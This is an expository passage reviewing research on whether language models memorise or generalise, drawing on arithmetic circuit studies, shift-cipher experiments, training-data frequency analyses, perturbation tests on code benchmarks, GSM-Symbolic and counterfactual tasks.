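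Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristics are parts of these digit groups. In Llama 3 8B, they found a neuron for even answers in the units group and one for answers from 900 to 999 in the hundreds group. They checked only a small selection of neurons, but the result shows how a collection of heuristics could be part of a more orderly calculation.

These accounts are weakest at explaining carrying. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped in units digits that add up to more than 9, the units digit of the answer changed but the tens digit usually did not go up by one, so something else in the model must handle carries.

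*The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models estimate the carry as a continuous quantity and then round it down. The study tested Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on adding three ten-digit numbers. The carry is 0 if the columns to the right add up to 0.98 of a unit in the current column, and 1 if they add up to 1.02. A small error in the estimate can therefore change the digit, and the model's mistakes did cluster near the values where the carry changes. There are nearly 10³⁰ ways to choose the three numbers, so the model cannot have stored the answers to more than a tiny fraction of the problems, and its mistakes look like those of a general but imprecise calculation.

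*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) found that the carry could be read from Olmo-3-7B's internal activity but not reliably controlled. On 64 pairs of problems, copying activity from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the complete answer that the changed carry should give. A more flexible method succeeded in 12.5% of cases at best. Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places, so these results do not show that the model lacks a procedure for carrying. But according to Dalton, nobody had yet established that a reasoning model uses a conventional algorithm.

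The training data may explain why large language models lack a clear procedure for carrying. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small model only on multiplication, with a space before each digit of the answer, and found that it did form an explicit representation of the carry. The paper argues that large language models' training data never forced them to carry systematically.

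### Stored sums or narrow machinery?

Merullo and colleagues leave open two explanations for why their edit damaged arithmetic. The model may have memorised the sums themselves, or it may calculate them with components that it uses for little else. Average curvature does not distinguish between these explanations, because a component has a low average if few of the tokens in the sample depend on it. This applies to a component that stores a single sum and, if sums are rare in the sample, to one that helps to add any two numbers.

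A large language model has enough room to memorise many sums. A table of every sum of two whole numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, each taking at most 11 bits. At Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, the table would use less than 0.05% of the capacity of a model with 7 billion parameters.

The circuit studies show that models have machinery that is specific to addition but works across many sums. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92. Another contains a feature (a recognisable pattern of internal activity) that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. Together the two pathways give 95. When asked how it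 got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school.

The same feature was active in texts with no written sum. In one list of academic references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volumes count up from 1959, so the answer is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the model was adding.

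The fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5 is like an entry in a small table, and the model applies it to problems it has probably not seen in that form. An edit that damaged such a table would impair arithmetic in general, causing errors on problems the model had not memorised.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a similar overlap in three Llama models, each of which used one small set of neurons for arithmetic written in symbols, in computer code and as word problems. When a model solved an addition or subtraction problem in one format but failed in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful attempt to the failed one corrected the failure more than 97% of the time. The copied activity may already have contained the answer, so this is better evidence that the formats share neurons than that these neurons do the calculation.

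The error in the sheep problem also fits damage to a calculation. The edited model answered 220, which has the correct hundreds and units digits but the wrong tens digit. We would expect this error if the edit had damaged part of a digit-by-digit method, though a single example is weak evidence.

I think narrow machinery is the more likely explanation for much of the damage, because Baeumel and colleagues found digit groups in the same model. But neither team tested whether the deleted components belong to those groups, and the model could also have stored many of the most common sums.

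### Fragile does not mean memorised

Merullo and colleagues place tasks on a continuum from memorisation to reasoning according to how much performance the model loses on each after an edit to its weights. The order depends partly on the edit. BalancedSubnet also removed most of the memorised web passages, yet the model kept 90% of its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 98% of its score on TriviaQA when answering without a source. Its score for sorting words into order fell from 13.6% to 0.4%, while the curvature edit left that score unchanged. Sorting words would therefore look more like memorisation than arithmetic does if tasks were ranked by the effects of BalancedSubnet.

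The edit's effect on a skill also depends on which layers it changes. Merullo and colleagues chose layers 23 to 25 because editing them worked well against memorised text. Nikankin and colleagues found that models compute the answers to sums in their middle and later layers. A skill that depends mainly on earlier layers would survive the edit no matter how the model had learned it.

The percentages also depend on how the tests are scored. One logic test involves deciding whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, so guessing gets about half the questions right. The model's score fell from 70.8% to 62.4%, so it kept 88% of its original score but only about 60% of its lead over guessing. That 60% is lower than the arithmetic figures in the table, which are for selected benchmarks. On a separate test of multi-step arithmetic, the score fell from 29.2% to 11.6%, so the model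 kept only 40%.

Curvature is also a limited measure of memorisation in image generators. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured how a model's loss curves as the image changes, rather than as the weights change. This curvature showed when a model began to memorise its training set, but not how many copies of a particular image it had trained on.

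Before anyone edited the weights, there was already separate evidence that models had memorised recited passages and random image labels, so the edits could help to show where the models stored them. Arithmetic needs separate evidence too, for example from checking whether a model does better on sums whose numbers are more common in its training data.

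## How training frequency affects answers on reasoning tasks

If a model answers by recall, it should do better on problems that were common in its training data than on equally hard problems that were rare. Researchers can check this without looking inside the model, but common problems are often easier. Sums with small numbers, for instance, appear more often in text and are also simpler to calculate. A fair test needs a task in which the common version is no easier than the rare one.

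### A cipher whose hardest version is the commonest

A shift cipher replaces each letter of a message with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. To decode FDW, written with a shift of 3, we count back three places from each letter and get CAT. The alphabet starts again at A after Z, so we can also decode by counting forward. For a shift of 25, we can count back 25 places or forward one. The smallest number of steps for a shift of n is therefore the smaller of n and 26 − n, which reaches its maximum of 13 when n is 13.

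A shift of 13 is by far the most common online. Because 13 is half of the alphabet's 26 letters, the same shift both encodes and decodes a message. People on internet forums use it, under the name rot-13, to hide puzzle solutions and plot spoilers. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) reports that shifts of 1 and 3 appear mostly in explanations of how ciphers work, and that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both decoded a shift of 13 more accurately than a shift of 2.

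Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, used the cipher to separate several influences on a model's answers. They sorted seven-letter strings into five groups by the probability that GPT-2, an older language model, assigned to them. The most probable group contained ordinary words such as "mariner" and "shrines", and the least probable contained nonsense such as "xcbrouw". They encoded 100 strings from each group with each of the 25 possible shifts and asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 to decode them.

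Different ways of answering should produce different patterns of accuracy.

| Way of answering | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| Following the rule exactly | 100% at every shift |
| Following the rule with occasional slips | Highest at shifts of 1 and 25, lowest at 13 |
| Relying on what was common in training | A sharp peak at 13 |
| Preferring likely words | Higher for ordinary words than for nonsense |

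The second pattern arises because errors accumulate over steps. Suppose a model gets each one-place step right 99% of the time. A seven-letter word with a shift of 1 takes 7 steps, and the chance of getting them all right is 0.99⁷, or 93%. With a shift of 13 it takes 91 steps, and the chance drops to 40%. With a shift of 25, the chance is 93% again if the model counts forward, because that takes only 7 steps. If the model could only count back, it would need 175 steps, and the chance would be 17%.

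A model can be subject to several of these influences at once, in which case its results should combine their patterns.

### What GPT-4 did

When GPT-4 had to answer immediately, it got nothing right for most shift sizes. Its average accuracy rose to 32% when the prompt asked for a chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before the answer, here the decoded letters, one per line. When Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers, GPT-4 was almost perfect. It could therefore do the arithmetic that the cipher requires, but did not do it reliably with letters.

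The results showed every pattern in the table except the first. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25. There was a peak at 13, where accuracy would have been lowest if slips were the only cause of error. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most likely words but only 26% of the least likely strings. At a shift of 4, which takes less than a third as many steps, it decoded 53% and 8%. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends.

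A statistical analysis of GPT-4's answers found that the number of steps, how often the shift appears in a large collection of web text, and the probability of the answer each had a significant effect after controlling for the others. The evidence on frequency comes mostly from the shift of 13, because the other common shifts, 1 and 3, are also easy.

GPT-4's mistakes show that it was calculating, at least in part. With a shift of 20, the letter B decodes to H, which is 20 places back or 6 forward. Moving 6 places in the wrong direction gives V. At shifts from 20 to 23, GPT-4's wrong letters were often of this kind, which we would not expect if it were only recalling stored answers.

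This kind of mistake may also help explain the peak, because shifting a letter 13 places forward or backward gives the same result, so mixing up the directions causes no error. Some of GPT-4's advantage at 13 may therefore come from the alphabet having 26 letters rather than from how often the shift occurs online.

### Right answers after wrong steps

Prabhakar and colleagues also compared the letters GPT-4 wrote in its steps with its final answer. The table shows the number of cases out of 100.

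| Steps and answer | Shift 4, likely words | Shift 4, unlikely strings | Shift 13, likely words | Shift 13, unlikely strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 19 | 7 | 15 | 7 |
| Steps right, answer wrong | 7 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Steps wrong, answer right | 34 | 1 | 55 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 78 | 29 | 65 |

For likely words at a shift of 13, the steps spelled the right word in only 16 cases, yet the final answer was right in 70. GPT-4 probably got most of the letters right and then completed a familiar word. If the steps produce S, T, A and Z, for example, "stay" is a more probable answer than "staz". The same preference causes errors when the correct answer is "staz". At a shift of 4, GPT-4's steps correctly spelled 21 of the unlikely strings, but its final answer was wrong for 14 of them.

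GPT-4 recovered from wrong steps on 19 unlikely strings at a shift of 13, but on only one at a shift of 4. A preference for likely words cannot explain this difference. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at a shift of 13, GPT-4 could also go directly from the coded text to the original, because it had memorised how the two correspond.

A model that does better at rot-13 than at other shifts can hardly have memorised the answers for strings like "xcbrouw", since nobody is likely to have posted them in rot-13 on a forum. It may instead have stored something more general, such as the 13 pairs of letters that rot-13 swaps. If it applies these pairs to a new string, it has generalised, even though it does better at 13 because it has seen that shift more often. A frequency effect is therefore not always a sign of memorisation in the strict sense.

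When the researchers told GPT-4 to go through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each letter, its accuracy was about as low as with no steps at all. Mistakes in the prompt's worked example, however, made little difference.

### How later models did

These results come from a model that is now several generations old. The effects were weaker in o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and trained to reason through a long chain of thought. McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that o1-preview's accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely (*When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, 2024).

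They also compared a shift of 13 with a shift of 12, which is almost as hard but much rarer. o1-preview did about equally well on both when the answers were likely, but better on 13 when they were less likely. It also wrote far more tokens to decode a shift of 12, even where its accuracy was nearly the same, so a rare version of a task can take a model more work without making it less accurate.

Some results for GPT-4o, a model without that training, look more like recall of particular answers. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) asked it to encode 25 English texts with a shift cipher, which it did without writing intermediate steps. It got 64% right at a shift of 3 and none at shifts of 6 or 9. This difference is weak evidence of recall, because 3 is both the easiest and the most common of the shifts tested. But GPT-4o encoded only 4% of random strings correctly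 at the same shift of 3, though they require just as many steps. The coded text is gibberish in both cases, so a preference for likely words in the answer can't explain the gap. GPT-4o had probably stored the coded forms of some English words.

The model could also express the cipher's rule as code. When Musawi and Lu asked it to write a program, the program worked every time, for both random strings and English, and at every shift tested.

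Models did not always do better on rot-13 than on other ciphers. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gave models three coded messages with their solutions and asked them to work out the rule and decode a fourth. The full o1 model solved 60% of the problems in rot-13 but 79% of those in Atbash, a cipher that reverses the alphabet. DeepSeek-R1 did better on rot-13 (73% against 59%), as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet (83% against 75%). Atbash may be easier to work out from examples, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of frequency. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so their results are a poor guide to how large the effects are in current models.

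### Comparing answers with phrase counts

Most questions don't come in a common but difficult version like rot-13. For ordinary test questions, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared the probabilities that models gave to answers with counts of related phrases in the models' training data. They used the Pythia models, whose training data, a collection called the Pile, is public. Their method has four steps:

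1. Take a phrase from a question and a phrase from its answer that are related in meaning, such as "capital of France" and "Paris".
2. Count how many training documents contain both phrases, and divide by the number of times the question phrase occurs.
3. Record the probability that the model gives to the answer phrase when it is asked the question.
4. Repeat for all the phrase pairs in a test, and calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of figures.

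A rank correlation compares only the order of the figures. Suppose three phrase pairs have the values 0.4, 0.1 and 0.01 in the training data, and 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 from the model. The order is the same, so the correlation is 1. If the two orders were unrelated, it would be about 0. Wang and colleagues call this correlation distributional memorisation.

They applied it to TriviaQA, GSM8K, translations between European languages, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, such as US history and law. The table gives the correlation for the phrase length that produced the strongest result.

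| Test | Rank correlation | Change in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Above 0.35 | Correlation rises |
| General knowledge (factual subjects in MMLU) | Above 0.25 | Correlation falls |
| Translation | Not significant | More phrase pairs that never occur together in the training data |
| School mathematics | Not significant | Less agreement between the two orders |

Neither the correlation for translation nor the one for mathematics was distinguishable from zero, so the two tasks can't be ranked. For short phrases, the correlation was weaker in MMLU subjects that call for reasoning than in factual subjects, but it was similar for longer phrases.

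Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorisation for factual questions and more on generalisation for reasoning. The trivia result supports the claim about factual questions, though a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about an eighth of the variation in rank. The claim about reasoning is less secure because they define generalisation as the opposite of distributional memorisation. A model therefore counts as generalising more when its answers follow the training data less closely, whether they get better or worse. This problem is serious in mathematics, where the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the word problems, so their answers provide little evidence of how a model reasons when it succeeds.

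### Why frequency does not prove recall

More relevant data also helps a model generalise. A model trained on thousands of documents that mention both "discount" and "percent" will probably be better at a new discount problem, because its training data contains more examples of the method. A correlation between phrase counts and answers would therefore appear whether the model had stored solutions or learned how to calculate them.

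Wang and colleagues raise this objection themselves. In all but the smaller models, scores on all four tests tended to rise with the number of related phrase pairs in the training data, and the researchers accept that better generalisation could explain this. They used the rank correlation to distinguish generalisation from memorisation, but it is open to the same objection. They had also checked that no long passages from the tests appeared in the Pile, so the models were not simply reciting test questions, but a model could still recall a fact that a training document states in other words.

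Phrase counts can even give the opposite result from tests that leave documents out of training. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found less counterfactual memorisation in news articles with more near-duplicates. Those near-duplicates would raise the phrase counts, so a model that had learned the text well would seem to have memorised more of it by Wang and colleagues' measure.

A later study, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), tracked distributional memorisation and TriviaQA accuracy through the training of Pythia models. Distributional memorisation peaked and then levelled off or fell slightly, while accuracy kept improving. The study measured memorisation using the longest run of words before each answer that also occurs in the training data, and about 72% of these runs were four tokens or shorter.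 The later gains in accuracy may therefore have come from facts whose parts lie further apart in a document, which a model could still have memorised.

To go beyond correlation, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test's instructions in wording either more or less like the training data. On TriviaQA, all five models did better with the more familiar wording. One version of OLMo scored 29% with it and 10% without, though for another model the difference was only 0.3 percentage points. On GSM8K, the models did slightly better with the less familiar wording, by at most 1.6 points. The researchers reported only one instruction of each kind per test, so some other difference in the wording could explain these results.

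### Tracing an answer to training documents

Another approach is to estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer. Training on a document moves the model's weights in a direction determined by the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. If a document and a test question have similar gradients, training on the document also improves the model's answer to the question.

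We measure the similarity by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. In a model with two weights, gradients of (3, 1) and (2, −1) give 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. A training step of size 0.01 on the document would lower the loss on the question by about 0.05.

Wang and colleagues added up such estimates over saved stages of Pythia's training, using 50 documents for each test question. Documents containing both phrases of a pair had more influence than those containing only the answer phrase. The influence was greatest for trivia, smaller for MMLU and smallest for translation. In larger models, it rose slightly for trivia and fell for MMLU and translation.

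This is better evidence that particular documents matter for trivia than the phrase counts are. The influence on translation is small, as one would expect of a skill that a model learns from a very large number of documents, each contributing a little. But a document's influence doesn't show that the model recalled it, because a document that teaches a general method can also have a gradient similar to that of a test question.

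The search also covered only documents that share a phrase with the test item, so it was unlikely to find documents that teach a procedure. A page that shows how to calculate the discount on a bicycle could help a model calculate the discount on a coat, even if the two problems share no numbers or key phrases. To find such pages, researchers would have to rank a broad sample of documents by influence, whatever their wording.

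For now, models' errors and internal activity are clearer evidence of learned procedures. Examples include GPT-4's tendency to count in the wrong direction and a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that helps add numbers ending in 6 and 9, even in texts with no written sum.

### New proofs and ordinary research work

When a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before, its training data cannot have contained the answer. In October 2026 an AI model solved such a problem, a central question in computer science. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of "true" or "false" for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the variables. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, better methods could slow this growth, but it would still be exponential.

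Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis. The notation means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, so it becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as problems get larger. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens. A version of the proof in the language Lean 4 lets a computer check each logical step.

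The model could not have recalled this proof, so finding it counts as generalisation. It may still have recalled many of the ideas behind it. The paper cites 92 earlier works, including a survey of the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Researchers at Anthropic worked with Claude on the presentation, so we cannot tell from the citations which ideas the model used to find the algorithm. An OpenAI model reached a similar result independently at about the same time, which may mean that the published literature already contained most of the necessary ideas.

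Models have been less impressive at ordinary research work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested them on tasks that staff at the research organisation Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models scored 65% on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including newer ones, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

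Reusing an idea is different from recalling an answer, and mathematicians reuse known techniques in most new proofs. The models may favour certain ideas because those ideas were common in the training data, much as GPT-4 favoured common words. To test this, researchers would have to count how often the ideas occur in the data, which the companies that built the leading models have not published.

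## Testing for memorisation by changing the question

Most AI companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't count how often a question appeared in it. But they can change the question and see whether the model still gets it right. A student who has memorised last year's exam answers will get the questions wrong if the teacher changes the numbers. Researchers call such a change a perturbation if it should not make the question harder.

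### Sudden and gradual failure

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, hypothesise that a memorised answer fails abruptly when the question changes slightly, while a learned skill fades gradually as the changes grow. To illustrate this, they had GPT-4o complete a Shakespeare poem it had memorised and a BBC text too recent to have been in its training data. As they corrupted more of the input, performance dropped suddenly on the poem but steadily on the BBC text.

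They turned the hypothesis into a sensitivity score for language models that work with computer code:

1. Make five altered versions of a benchmark question, each further from the original than the last.
2. Give the model all six versions, three times each, and average its performance on each version.
3. Calculate the drop in performance from each version to the next.
4. Take the largest of these five drops as the score.

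They paraphrased the questions that were in English. In the questions that consisted of code, they replaced more and more of the variable names with random ones, which doesn't affect what the code does.

Suppose a model's performance on the six versions is 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.38. The largest drop is from 0.85 to 0.45, so the sensitivity is 0.40. If performance fell evenly from 0.90 to 0.40 in five steps, the sensitivity would be 0.10. Sensitivity therefore measures how suddenly performance falls rather than the total loss, which is about the same in both cases.

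The score has to come from individual questions, because if five questions each had a sudden drop at a different level, their average would look like a gentle slope. The score also depends on how well the model does on the original question. A model that fails it scores 0, because its performance can't drop any further.

### Eight code models on 19 benchmarks

Djiré and colleagues applied the test to eight open models with between 7 and 33 billion parameters. The 19 benchmarks covered five kinds of programming task.

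| Task | Typical sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Summarising code in English | Below 0.3 |
| Writing code from a description | Mostly below 0.4 |
| Writing tests for existing code | 0.4–0.7 |
| Repairing bugs: Defects4J | 0.2–0.4 |
| Repairing bugs: other benchmarks | 0.5–0.8 |
| Finding security flaws: CVEFixes | Below 0.1 |
| Finding security flaws: other benchmarks | 0.4–0.8 |

The model StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems. This was far above its scores on other benchmarks and above other models' scores on APPS.

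The low scores on Defects4J and CVEFixes were surprising because both have been public for years and researchers had long suspected that models were trained on them. Defects4J is a collection of real bugs from Java projects, and CVEFixes consists of patches for publicly catalogued security flaws. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to generalise from this material instead of memorising it. They also conclude from the varied scores across tasks and benchmarks that memorisation versus generalisation is "not a binary distinction but rather a spectrum".

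### Does sensitivity track the training data?

The StarCoder result has some independent support, because Djiré and colleagues list APPS among the datasets used to train it. But they also list CodeContest, another of the 19 benchmarks, and StarCoder's sensitivity did not stand out on that benchmark.

*LessLeak-Bench* (2025) allows a wider check because it compared 83 programming benchmarks with the training data of the first StarCoder model. An automatic search through 46 million files found possible duplicates, and experienced programmers then checked each one by hand. The table shows the overlap they found next to the sensitivity scores.

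| Benchmark | Task | Sensitivity | Items found in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | Writing tests | 0.4–0.7 | 100% |
| BigCodeBench | Writing tests | 0.4–0.7 | 0% |
| ConDefects | Repairing bugs | About 0.7 | 0.3% |
| Defects4J | Repairing bugs | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4% |
| Devign | Finding security flaws | 0.4–0.8 | 0.3% |
| VulnPatchPairs | Finding security flaws | 0.4–0.8 | 0% |

Djiré and colleagues found that QuixBugs and BigCodeBench had very similar patterns of sensitivity scores across models, whereas QuixBugs should score much higher if sensitivity mainly reflected memorisation. ConDefects had the highest sensitivity of the repair benchmarks but hardly any overlap. The comparison is imperfect because they tested StarCoder's successor and seven other models, whose training data differed. Still, these figures give little reason to read a high score as a sign of memorisation.

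Djiré and colleagues accept that a high score can also mean that a model lacks the knowledge to solve the altered question. Their changes may make some questions harder. Replacing a variable name like "total_price" with a random one removes a clue to what the code is for, so a human programmer might also do worse.

One of their benchmarks, LBPP, could have helped separate the two explanations. It contains 161 Python problems written to be absent from training data, and was released in July 2024. A model trained before then can't have memorised the answers, so its sensitivity on LBPP shows how much the changes alone reduce its performance. Djiré and colleagues single out APPS and MBPP, another set of Python problems, when discussing their results, but they don't compare LBPP with the older benchmarks.

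The score is also hard to interpret when a question has only two possible answers, such as whether some code contains a security flaw. Suppose a model decides by tossing a coin. If it answers each version three times, its average on any version is 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Over six versions, there is about a 96% chance that the average falls at least once, and the smallest possible fall is 0.33. A model that is guessing would therefore seem highly sensitive. A model that calls all code flawed would have a sensitivity of 0, because renaming variables never changes its answer. The very low scores on CVEFixes could come from real skill or from a habit of giving the same answer whatever the code, and Djiré and colleagues do not discuss the second possibility.

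### Signs that models had memorised Defects4J

Other evidence suggests that some models have memorised parts of Defects4J. In *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024) gave an older model, codegen-multi, the first lines of a corrected function from the benchmark. The model wrote the next 12 lines exactly, including the programmers' comments.

They then tested how often models could correctly predict the next five tokens of such files. Codegen-multi succeeded 82% of the time on Defects4J, 34 percentage points more than on Java code from 2024. For Gemma 2, a newer model, the gap was 14 points. Llama 3.1 did about equally well on all the benchmarks, but every family of models did best on Defects4J. The families included StarCoder 2 and Code Llama, versions of which Djiré and colleagues also tested. *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data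 Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work in which ChatGPT also recognised several Defects4J items.

Ramos and colleagues also found that 80% of the software projects behind Defects4J are in The Stack, the public collection of code from which StarCoder's training data came. *LessLeak-Bench* reported a figure of only 0.4%, but it counted benchmark items rather than projects, and a project can be in the collection without the correction that the benchmark asks for. *LessLeak-Bench* also compared benchmark items with whole training files, so it may have missed a short item inside a long file.

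A model could have memorised Defects4J and still have low sensitivity. The bugs in Defects4J come from popular projects, and programmers often copy and adapt popular code. A model trained on many slightly different versions of the same file may be able to recall it even when the variables have new names. Djiré and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, describing it as generalisation confined to the immediate neighbourhood of a memorised item. This possibility also fits Shilov and colleagues' finding that altered copies of a passage strengthen a model's memory of it.

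The range of sensitivity scores is weak evidence that memorisation is a spectrum. Differences in the items' difficulty, number of near-copies and form of answer would produce a range of scores even if every item were either fully memorised or not memorised at all.

### New names and numbers

Other researchers make a single kind of change and measure the drop in accuracy. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 school word problems from GSM8K and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled each template in 50 ways, giving 5,000 new problems, and tested 25 models. A model that had learned how to solve the problems should do equally well on the originals and the variants.

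The results differed widely between models:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 (instruction-tuned) | 42.0% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0% | 74.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% |

Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. We would expect this if models had memorised some of the answers, because a memorised answer is still correct when the names change but is usually wrong when the numbers change. We would also expect it if the new numbers made the arithmetic harder.

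Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original problems had leaked into training data. They also propose that the models only imitate solution steps seen in training and do not reason at all. The drops in accuracy are too small to support such a broad claim. Even if memorisation caused the whole drop for Gemma 2 9B, the model still solved 79% of problems whose exact numbers it had probably never seen.

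Some of the drops may be due to chance, because each original score comes from only 100 problems. A model that gets 87% of such problems right on average could easily score anywhere from 80% to 94% on one set of 100. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov made this kind of statistical objection in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). Mirzadeh and colleagues reject the statistical model behind the objection, arguing that an ideal reasoner who understood a question would get it right every time. They concede that their results would not be statistically significant under that model.

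Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models. Using a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others, they found a significant change in accuracy for only eight. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the original problems. Once they allowed for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

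Długosz and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drop in each model. For Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the calculations. Phi-2 had apparently used the right method but made mistakes in the arithmetic.

For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no explanation other than reliance on patterns learned in training. But even these two showed a significant drop only when the prompt contained the standard worked examples. When Długosz and colleagues rewrote those examples in four other styles, the drop was no longer significant. The familiar wording may have led the models to recall stored solutions, or the models may be sensitive to prompt format.

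### Clauses that should make no difference

Mirzadeh and colleagues found the largest drops in accuracy when they added an irrelevant clause to problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Clauses of this kind lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%.

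The models may have subtracted because similar clauses in their training data usually called for subtraction. Or they may have inferred, as people often do, that the small kiwis mattered because the question included them.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, tested the second explanation. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their altered problems, so the post used Claude Opus 4.6 to add new clauses to 945 problems. Accuracy fell by a similar amount to the original drop. The post then used GPT-5.5 to check whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. On these, accuracy for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which could be chance.

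GPT-4o was also in the original study, so better models cannot explain the whole change. Much of its earlier drop probably came from clauses that made the question ambiguous. But the filter was strict enough to remove a clause saying that an item had been on sale at another price the month before, which most people would probably ignore. The rerun shows that these models can ignore plainly irrelevant clauses, but it doesn't show that all their other mistakes were reasonable.

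### Changing the rules

A larger change keeps the general procedure but alters one of the rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) call tasks changed in this way counterfactual tasks. One is addition in base 9, where each column carries at 9 instead of 10. To add 35 and 27, we first add 5 and 7, which makes one nine with 3 left over. We write 3, carry 1 and get 63, where ordinary addition gives 62.

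Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, all from 2023 or earlier, on counterfactual versions of 11 tasks. In one task, the models had to write programs in a version of Python that counts positions in a list from 1 instead of 0. In another, they had to judge whether chess openings were legal when the knights and bishops had swapped places.

A model might fail such a task only because it misunderstood the new rule. Wu and colleagues checked for this by asking simpler questions, such as which number comes after a given number in base 9. A model that understands the rule will say that 20 comes after 18.

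The models did better than chance on most of the counterfactual tasks but consistently worse than on the ordinary versions. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures specific to the usual rules.

This is stronger evidence of narrow skill than of memorised answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku's feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9, for instance, would be useless in base 9, where no number ends in 9. A model can therefore do badly on counterfactual tasks without having memorised any of its answers to the ordinary questions.

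### Knights and knaves

In all these studies, nobody knows exactly which questions the models saw in training. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* by training models on their own puzzles.

The puzzles concern people who are either knights, who always tell the truth, or knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Ann says "Bob is a knave" and Bob says "We are both knights". If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, but then her statement that Bob is a knave would be true. Bob must therefore be a knave, and Ann, who has told the truth, a knight. If Bob instead says "At least one of us is a knave", similar reasoning shows that Ann is the knave and Bob the knight. A model that repeated its memorised answer to the first puzzle would get the second wrong.

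Xie and colleagues combine accuracy and consistency in one score:

score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after a change).

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 30 of those 90 after a change, its score is 0.9 × (1 − 30/90) = 0.6. A model that solves only 10, and still solves 3 of them after the change, scores 0.07. Multiplying by accuracy prevents a model that solves few puzzles from appearing to have memorised them.

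An unreliable general method can also produce a positive score. If a model has an independent 50% chance of solving any puzzle, it solves half of them and then fails on half of those after the change, so its score is 0.25 even though it has memorised nothing. A success rate of p gives a score of p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is 0.5.

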